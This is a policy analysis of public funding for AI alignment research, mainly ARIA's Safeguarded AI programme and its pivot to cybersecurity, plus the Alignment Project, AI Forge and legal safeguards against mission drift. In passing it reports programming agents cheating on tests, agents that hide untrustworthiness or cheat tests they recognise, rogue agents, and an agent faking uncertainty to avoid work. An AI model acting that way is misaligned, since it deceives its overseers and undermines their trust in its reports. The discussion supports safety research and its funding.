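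Dalrymple hoped that one such demonstration would eventually lead to an international agreement. He thought rival developers might agree to use their most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if they believed that the research needed to make the world safe for less restricted AI would take under 15 years and that gatekeepers would meanwhile preserve more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In an example from a revised version of the plan, people currently expect about 30 years and 3%, and a successful programme changes that to 13 years and 6%. These numbers come from a simplified model of how rivals behave, and nobody has measured them.

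The programme had three parts. The first would build the mathematical language, the proof checker and software for people to use them. The second would adapt powerful AI models to build the mathematical models, search for proofs and train systems that could pass the proof checker. The third would try everything out in real industries.

Dalrymple planned to make the first part's tools free and open but to keep the second part secret. He wrote that the machine-learning work "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. A method for making AI reliably meet a specification would also work when the specification is harmful.

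### The award that ARIA cancelled

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning part of the programme. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single British non-profit. Companies and universities could bid only by creating a separate non-profit. The non-profit's board would have to ensure that decisions about the technology served "humanity and society at large". The non-profit also needed excellent computer security and at least £3.6 million from other funders.

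ARIA had paid a handful of teams to prepare full bids of up to 50 pages. The bids were due on 1 October, and the winner was to start work at the beginning of 2026.

There was no winner. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He said that both his own impressions and METR's measurements showed AI models improving faster than he had expected, and that he was responding to the last four or five leading models. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to fund.

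Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the bidders. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then chief executive, on a call soon afterwards. The interview gives no date, but Dalrymple says it was close to the deadline for bids, so it was probably around the end of September.

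A research council might have felt obliged to finish the competition and fund the best bid, even if nobody still believed in the project, whereas ARIA could stop. But the people who made the decision all worked for ARIA, and the interview mentions no outside reviewer. If they had been wrong, or had just grown tired of a difficult project, nobody could have overruled them.

The technical prediction seems to have been good. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), a letter to a technology society, cites a test with more than 12,000 specifications for small programs. Ordinary AI models wrote code and proved that it met the specification in 82% of tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The letter also describes a team that used a general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite a widely used compression program. The team proved that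 decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. But these examples involve software, and a power grid in a storm is much harder to describe mathematically.

ARIA may have given up a software maintainer as well as a research team. The non-profit was meant to take over maintenance of the programme's software in August or September 2027. Ammann later listed the question of who would maintain those tools after the programme ends that December as one of its unsolved problems.

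### From gatekeepers to secure software

ARIA next changed the third part of the programme. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on uses such as energy and transport, and chose to concentrate on cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few. In one of the existing projects, researchers had interviewed more than 80 people working in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of how the supplies move.

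ARIA explained that the original plan depended on companies not making dangerous AI openly available, and that events had now ruled this out. A gatekeeper for the power grid would still make the grid safer, but it could no longer be part of a scheme in which powerful AI reached the public only through gatekeepers.

By the end of April 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple had served almost three years, the usual first term, and stayed as an adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a strength, because a new director brings new ideas and contacts. Ammann had worked on the programme since before its launch, so this was about as gentle as a change of director can be.

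A new plan followed in May. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million would go to the open tools. She wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with software security.

She explains the choice in her letter to the technology society. AI models can now find security flaws that experts missed for decades, including one that went unnoticed for 27 years in a very carefully checked operating system. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but repairs take time, and each one fixes a single flaw. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, as DARPA's HACMS programme showed on a helicopter. Until recently such proofs took too much expert labour for most software, and Ammann hopes AI can change that.

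In October 2026 ARIA announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Under the call's terms, teams work in eight-week cycles, and independent hackers attack what they build.

The programme has kept much of its original mathematics. The researchers still want to describe physical systems as well as software, to include neural networks in their models and to limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. ARIA said the existing contracts for this work would not change. Energy and transport remain possible later uses. Resilience was already an aim in Dalrymple's first plan, which included defending society against "rogue AIs".

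But the programme's relationship to alignment has changed. Ammann writes that the benefit of AI-written proofs still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are", and that her team would watch whether the leading models stay steerable through 2030, which leaves the work of keeping them steerable to others. Proof checking limits how much the programme must trust these models, but most of its current work protects software from attack and does not give AI systems the right goals.

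The programme's leadership may have changed again. The programme's page still listed Ammann as director in mid-October 2026, but by 2 December it listed no director, without explanation. The page may be incomplete, but if she has left, her successor will be the third director in a year and will take over with about twelve months of the programme left.

### Does the name matter?

In August 2026 ARIA reorganised the broad themes under which it funds research. The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes Kathleen Fisher as saying that ARIA had combined 14 themes into seven. "Mathematics for Safe AI", which contained Safeguarded AI, became part of "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

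ARIA added a note to the web page for Dalrymple (2023), the paper that set out the old theme. According to the note, the theme's remit "continues in full" for future programmes and small grants, and the change affected no active funding. This is a clearer promise than either government made when it renamed its AI safety institute.

The new theme also includes some research that would have fitted under the old name. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on models that learn to supply a checkable proof with each answer, as part of the nearly £50 million Scaling Trust programme.

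The risk lies in the next round of decisions. A director with no interest in safety would have looked out of place under the old name. Trust is a much wider subject, so the same director could propose secure payments between AI shopping agents without anyone thinking the theme had changed.

### Tools that AI companies can train on

The new plan comes closest to capability research in its tools, which AI companies may use to train their next models. Dalrymple said in the November interview that companies are "eager for new, challenging tasks" for this training. ARIA will release its tools and examples for free, so a company could train a model to write a firewall and prove that it works.

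Dalrymple called this "a win-win". Companies get better training material, and their models become better at formal reasoning. Those models then make ARIA's tools more valuable, because they can prove more software secure.

He also gave a reason directly related to alignment. An AI system that only has to pass a set of tests can learn to cheat on them, as the programming agents that METR studied did. A proof has to cover every case, so it is much harder to fake. A model trained on proofs may therefore get less practice at cheating.

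This benefit has limits. Ammann acknowledges that a proof is only as good as the specification behind it. If a company lets the model write its own specification, the model might write one that is easy to satisfy but doesn't capture what the company needs. And a model that has learned to write honest proofs could still deceive a user about something nobody can express mathematically, such as whether a business plan is wise.

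The two gains could also be very unequal. A company that trains a model on ARIA's tasks would benefit immediately and could use the improved reasoning for any purpose. The public would benefit only if water companies, hospitals and phone makers installed the verified software, and they are often slow to replace old systems.

How much this matters depends on what the companies would do without ARIA. They were already training models on formal mathematics, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. ARIA's exercises will add little to capability if the companies can easily make their own. But if ARIA's tools are as valuable to the companies as Dalrymple suggests, the tools will speed up capability progress at least somewhat.

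It is unclear from the original plan whether this counts as drift. ARIA always meant to publish the tools, so it has not released anything it promised to keep secret. That promise covered the machine-learning work, which was to stay inside an organisation whose board would weigh each release. AI companies may now develop similar abilities under their own rules. ARIA's defenders would reply that this would have happened anyway, and that an £18 million non-profit couldn't have prevented it.

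### A laboratory for cheaper AI

ARIA's £50 million Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed for cheaper AI hardware, is much more clearly capability research. "Inference" means running an AI model after its training. The lab didn't drift from alignment, though, because the programme behind it, Scaling Compute, was always about cost.

Cheaper computing would help alignment researchers too. If the cost of running a model fell by half, a university group could run twice as many experiments for the same money. But a company could also run twice as many agents, and companies have far more money than universities. The lab will probably do more for capability than for safety, even though nobody at ARIA intends any harm.

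Looking at one programme can be misleading about an agency's overall direction. ARIA could run Safeguarded AI exactly as Dalrymple first planned and still become mainly a funder of AI capability, because one hardware laboratory costs almost as much as the whole safety programme. The ARIA Act wouldn't prevent this, because safety isn't among the benefits it lists.

### Was it sound adaptation or drift?

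A manager who adapts sensibly and a manager who drifts may give the same explanation, that the world has changed. Some questions would help to tell them apart, and this table applies them to Safeguarded AI:

| Question | Signs of adaptation | Signs of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Did new evidence defeat the old plan, or did another plan just become more attractive? | General AI models learned to write proofs without ARIA's £18 million | AI progress did not make gatekeepers for power grids useless |
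| Is anyone still working on the original problem? | The mathematical research continues | ARIA dropped its plan to train AI systems that could pass a gatekeeper |
| Would the new work reduce danger even if it made AI no more useful? | Secure software protects people from AI attacks | The training exercises also improve models for every other purpose |
| Did the safeguards survive the change? | The tools were always going to be public | The non-profit, with its board and security rules, disappeared |

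The decision to cancel the award does well on the first question, which I think matters most. Dalrymple had a specific reason to think the money would be wasted, and could cite an outside organisation's measurements. ARIA had also asked bidders to predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI, so it had seen the problem before it stopped the competition. Spending £18 million to copy what companies were about to produce would have been a poor way to support alignment.

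The move to cybersecurity is harder to classify. It would reduce a real danger, whether the attacker was a criminal using an AI model or a model acting on its own. ARIA decided that the world probably wouldn't agree to the original solution in time, but it never showed that the original problem had been solved or had become unimportant. Its judgement may be right, though a programme's leaders would give the same reason if they simply found a difficult goal less appealing than an urgent and popular one.

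On balance, Safeguarded AI seems to have moved from alignment toward security more than toward capability. Judged by the table, a programme that dropped its theorists to make chatbots more helpful would have moved toward capability, because its new work would do little for safety if it did not improve the product, and companies would have paid for it themselves.

How ARIA's tools are used could still change this judgement. If by the end of 2027 several AI companies are training models on them but hardly anyone is running the verified software, the programme will have helped capability more than security, through a series of reasonable decisions by people who care about AI safety.

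## Which arrangements would best protect a public alignment programme?

The best protection would probably combine a law that names safety as the programme's purpose, money set aside for each grant when the agency signs it, and a public review whenever anyone wants to change the programme's goals. No existing scheme has all of these. Governments already pay for alignment research, but mostly through small or short schemes that ministers could end without changing any law.

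### What governments already fund

The AI Security Institute launched Britain's main scheme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It began with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, Microsoft and others joined, and by February 2026 the total had passed £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders, including Canadian and Australian government bodies, UKRI, ARIA, several philanthropic funds, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. More than 60 projects have won grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

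AI companies have an interest in what such a fund supports. OpenAI says its money does not influence how the institute selects projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the fund's money, so the fund could survive without it. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, sits on the project's advisory board, but so do the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

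The project's future is less certain than its first round suggested. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. By August the institute was telling researchers that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Between those two statements, the prime minister abolished the institute's parent department. The abolition and the change of plan may be unconnected, but Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

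The institute's extra £120 million doesn't guarantee more alignment research either. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards, but doesn't mention alignment. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same Budget put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The Alignment Project has raised less than that in total to prevent such incidents.

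The American government assigned similar research to DARPA. In July 2025, a week before Britain launched its project, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (working out why an AI system behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within limits) and adversarial robustness (resisting attempts to fool it). DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the programme, AI Forge, in June 2026.

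Much of the agenda in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) is alignment research. It asks universities to study models that learn the wrong goal in training, agents that may secretly be untrustworthy, and tests that an agent could cheat once it recognises them. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit.

But military and intelligence users have a lot of influence over AI Forge. DARPA chose the problems after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the contractor-run programme website, lists 13 government sponsors, 11 of them from defence or intelligence. A Governing Council picks the winners, who get 12 months. In the first round, they got at most $1.5 million. An NSF official promised that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities"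 for national security.

DARPA also plans to revise the list of problems every six months. The June list had five problems under interpretability, and the second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has two. DARPA seems to have mostly regrouped the rest, and it added a problem that matters a great deal for alignment, which is controlling AI systems that do research on their own. Still, a team that had spent the summer planning a project on automated explanations would no longer have an obvious heading to apply under.

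In a third scheme, reliability and capability research could easily share a budget. In March 2026 Britain announced a Fundamental AI Research Lab, with up to £40 million over six years. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* said the lab could tackle hallucinations and unpredictability, and also "unlock new capabilities". The call for bids set no research priorities beyond "novel fundamental AI development", according to Research Connect's *Opportunity to Lead a Fundamental AI Research Lab*.

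By June the single lab had become two, at University College London and Oxford, with up to £60 million in funding. Ministers now emphasised AI that was cheaper, easier to adopt and less dependent on foreign companies, and UKRI promised support for spin-outs. The lab was never meant to be an alignment programme, so no such programme had been redirected. But a model that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and easier to sell, so the labs could spend all their funding on capability and still do what the government asked.

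| Scheme | Public and private money | Who chooses the projects | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | AI Security Institute | One round so far |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Governing Council | 12 months per project |
| Two fundamental AI labs | Up to £60 million | Peer-review panel | Six years, but only about £8 million each before an assessment in autumn 2026 |

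### Plans for something larger

Few people have published a detailed plan for an alignment agency built like DARPA. The Tony Blair Institute came close in June 2023, when it proposed a laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI, with initial funding equivalent to ARIA's. It argued that controlling advanced AI was an unsolved research problem, so regulators would need to work unusually closely with researchers. It hoped Sentinel would eventually advise an international regulator as well as a British one.

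Two months earlier, before he led the government's AI safety work, Hogarth had suggested a more drastic arrangement in the Financial Times, in which governments would confine the most ambitious AI research to one highly secure facility, partly modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. His main concern was the race between companies.

The British government instead set up a taskforce inside a department, and the taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute. This let the government start quickly and hire good people, but ministers kept control of the institute's agenda.

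### Writing safety into the law

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own research office, and reactor development to another agency. A law for an alignment agency could make the same separation through two provisions that ARIA's Act lacks. One would state that the agency exists to reduce the risk of AI systems acting against people's intentions, and the other would bar grants made mainly for economic benefit.

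A legal purpose lasts only until a legislature changes it. In 2024, for example, Congress ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Still, changing a law is slower and more public than changing a framework document.

The main drawback is lost flexibility. Under strict wording, a programme manager may have to reject a promising project because it would also help companies. A minister, however, can interpret loose wording to cover almost anything.

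### Paying in advance

In 1998 Parliament created Nesta, a body to support science, technology and the arts, with a £250 million endowment from the National Lottery. When a new government cut back public bodies in 2010, it turned Nesta into an independent charity that still benefited from the endowment. A body that relied on an annual grant would have been much easier to close.

An endowment would be expensive for a large programme. An agency earning 3% a year above inflation would need about £850 million at the start to spend £100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for ten years. That is more than twice the largest annual budget planned for ARIA. Spending the same amount indefinitely would require about £3.3 billion. The Treasury generally dislikes paying for things before it has to, and money held in the endowment couldn't be spent on current needs such as hospitals.

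An endowment does not fix an agency's goals either. Nesta was endowed in 1998 to support inventors, but in 2021 its leaders decided to concentrate on early childhood, healthy lives and household carbon emissions.

### Sharing the programme between countries

CERN's member states share its costs according to their national income. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave CERN. The chancellor overruled him within a fortnight, after protests from scientists. Even if Austria had left, CERN would have lost only about 2% of its budget. An alignment programme with ten similar funders would be much harder for one government to close than a purely British one.

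The Alignment Project already splits its funding between countries on a small scale. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a Canadian government-backed programme chose to fund four Canadian researchers as part of the project. If the British institute lost interest, Canada could in principle keep paying its own researchers.

However, countries usually want something in return for their money. The European Space Agency places contracts with companies in each member state roughly in proportion to what that state pays, even if the best company is elsewhere. An alignment programme with the same rule might have to fund a weak team because its government had contributed. Agreeing on a budget among many governments also takes far longer than getting the two signatures a DARPA programme manager needs.

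### Protecting the people in charge

A fixed term did not protect ARPA-H's first director, because the president could still remove her. Britain gives stronger protection to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. The holder serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can end it early only if both Houses of Parliament request it. An alignment agency's director could serve a shorter term under a similar rule, or dismissal could require approval from a committee of MPs.

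Legal limits on dismissing officials protect them only to the extent that courts are willing to enforce those limits. By law, a US president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in March 2025 Trump fired two of them, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to do so.

Protecting directors from dismissal also protects bad ones. An ARPA-style agency depends heavily on the judgement of a few people, so even a mediocre director who can't be removed could waste several years of research. A term of five or six years would limit the damage.

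### Publishing orders and reviewing changes

The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury take over interest-rate policy from the Bank in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury must put its order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. No government is known to have used the power. Ministers could have a similar power over an alignment agency. The same rules would apply to conditions attached to the agency's grant, since such conditions are the easiest way for a minister to redirect ARIA.

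Making ministers publish their orders does not stop them from influencing the programme in private conversations, and may make such conversations more common. Orders on national security may have to stay secret at first, so the law would have to let ministers delay publishing them.

The Climate Change Act 2008 provides a precedent for reviewing changes of goals. A minister who wants to alter one of Britain's limits on emissions must first get advice from the independent Climate Change Committee, and must publish her reasons if she doesn't follow it. An alignment agency could have a panel with the same role, and the agency's own leaders would also have to consult it before closing or replacing a major programme.

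The review panel would need a deadline, perhaps sixty days, because ARIA's ability to stop a failing project within weeks is one of its best features. The panel would give advice but have no veto. Reviewers from the same field may still protect their friends' projects. The arrangement can also become a political target, as the Climate Change Act did in 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it.

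### One programme and four shocks

Suppose Parliament creates an alignment agency with £100 million a year for ten years. Each year the agency signs £100 million of new grants, and it pays each grant in four equal annual instalments. It pays out £25 million in its first year, £50 million in its second, £75 million in its third and £100 million in its fourth, ignoring inflation and staff costs.

In year five, a new government cuts the budget by 30%, to £70 million. The agency owes £75 million that year on grants it has already signed. If the Treasury has taken back the unspent money from the early years, the agency cannot fund anything new and must cut £5 million from research already under way.

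If the agency was allowed to keep that money, it has £150 million in reserve (£75 million, £50 million and £25 million from its first three years), which is exactly what it still owes. It can pay its existing grants in full and spend its new £70 million on new ones, so the cut reduces only new work, by 30%. Setting aside the full value of each grant at signing protects researchers nearly as well as an endowment and costs far less. The law would have to protect the reserve, because £150 million in the bank looks like spare money, as the reserves at ARPA-E and SPRIND do.

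The new Secretary of State also wants the agency to make British AI companies more competitive, and asks it to spend £40 million of next year's grants on this. The agency refers her to its legal purpose. She replies that customers buy AI they trust, so helping companies build trustworthy products is alignment research. This is a fairly good argument, and the UK government used a version of it when it launched the Alignment Project. It claimed that solving alignment would remove a barrier to adoption and maintain Britain's "competitive edge".

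The programme's purpose alone might not stop the minister, so the other protections matter. She has to publish her request as a formal order. The review panel then asks whether the new work would reduce danger even if it made AI no more useful, a test that also helped in judging Safeguarded AI. It finds that £30 million of the £40 million would go to work that fails this test. She can still ask Parliament to approve the order, but setting up her own competitiveness fund would be quicker and less embarrassing.

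Suppose that in year six a security agency offers the programme £30 million a year. The offer would be hard to refuse because it would exactly replace the money the programme had lost. The agency wants tools for detecting rogue AI agents, delivered within six months, and wants to keep some of the results secret. Detecting rogue agents is clearly safety research, so neither the programme's legal purpose nor its review panel would give the director much reason to object. Over several years, though, theorists would probably leave for places where they could publish.

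Other funders help here, as does a rule that no outside body may provide more than, say, 15% of the total budget. With its own funding down to £70 million, the programme could then accept only about £12 million, and the security agency would have to pay someone else for the rest. The reserve also helps, because a director who can keep her promises to researchers is freer to turn money down. Published orders help less, because the agency has a legitimate claim to secrecy. By contrast, most of AI Forge's sponsors are security bodies, although it expects universities to release their results under open-source licences.

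The last shock is a success in year seven, when a team finds a way to make an AI agent recognise that a task is beyond its abilities and ask a person for help. This would make agents safer, and DARPA wants research on the same problem. It would also make them more useful at work, and three AI companies call within a week. The programme manager could spend her next £20 million improving the method for office software, or finding out whether a more capable agent could learn to fake uncertainty to avoid work.

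The arrangements that restrain ministers do not help here, because no minister is involved. Secure funding and a director whom nobody can dismiss may even make things worse, because they leave less to stop the agency from following its own enthusiasm. A review panel could recommend that the agency hand the method over to companies once they are willing to pay for it, and spend its own money on the question about faking. The agency would lose some of its best researchers to those companies, but it would be doing work that nobody else would fund.

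| Device | 30% cut | Minister wants competitiveness | Security agency as main user | Result that improves commercial models | What it can weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety purpose in law | Little help | Strong if the wording is narrow | Little help, because security work fits | Some help | Sharing costs, because funders with other aims may stay away |
| Endowment or reserve | Strong | Some help, because she can't attach conditions to money already paid | Some help, because the director can refuse money | No help | Outside review, because a bad report costs the agency nothing |
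| Several funders or countries | Some help | Some help | Strong if no user pays a large share | Little help, especially if companies are funders | Safety purpose, because each funder brings its own aims |
| Fixed terms, removal only for cause | No help | Some help until the term ends | Little help | No help, and may protect a director who drifts | Outside review, because the director can ignore it |
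| Published directions | No help, because a cut isn't a direction | Strong | Little help, because of secrecy | No help | Protection of leaders, because ministers may turn to appointments instead |
| Outside review of changed goals | No help | Some help | Some help if members can see secret work | Strong | The freedom of programme managers to act quickly |

### Which devices are worth their cost?

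The reserve looks like the best value, because the budget cut is the most likely of the four shocks and the reserve protects against it almost completely. An agency in the United States may need a reserve slightly less, because Congress can protect its budget, as it did for ARPA-E when a president wanted to close it, though Congress can't prevent every delay.

Outside review comes next because it is cheap and is the only arrangement in the table that protects strongly against drift. It should go with the reserve, since an agency whose funding ministers can't easily cut needs outsiders to tell it when it has strayed from its purpose. Reviewers can judge changes against a purpose set in law, and publishing directions gives them the information they need.

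Strong protection for the director is harder to justify because, although it would help most against a hostile minister, it would do the most damage if the director lost interest in alignment. A fixed term, with a requirement to publish the reasons for any early dismissal, may be a sensible compromise.

International funding is worth having if other countries offer it, but waiting for a treaty could delay the research by years. Britain could instead begin with its own agency and let others join, as happened with the Alignment Project.

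Some of this could start at ARIA without a new Act. If the Treasury agreed, the government could let ARIA keep enough money to cover every alignment grant it has signed. Ministers could also promise in the framework document, which is due for revision, to publish any condition that affects research. ARIA could give Safeguarded AI and its successors an outside panel like the one that oversees its climate-cooling research. A later minister could undo the promises about money and publication as easily as they were made, so they would serve as a trial before legal protection is added.
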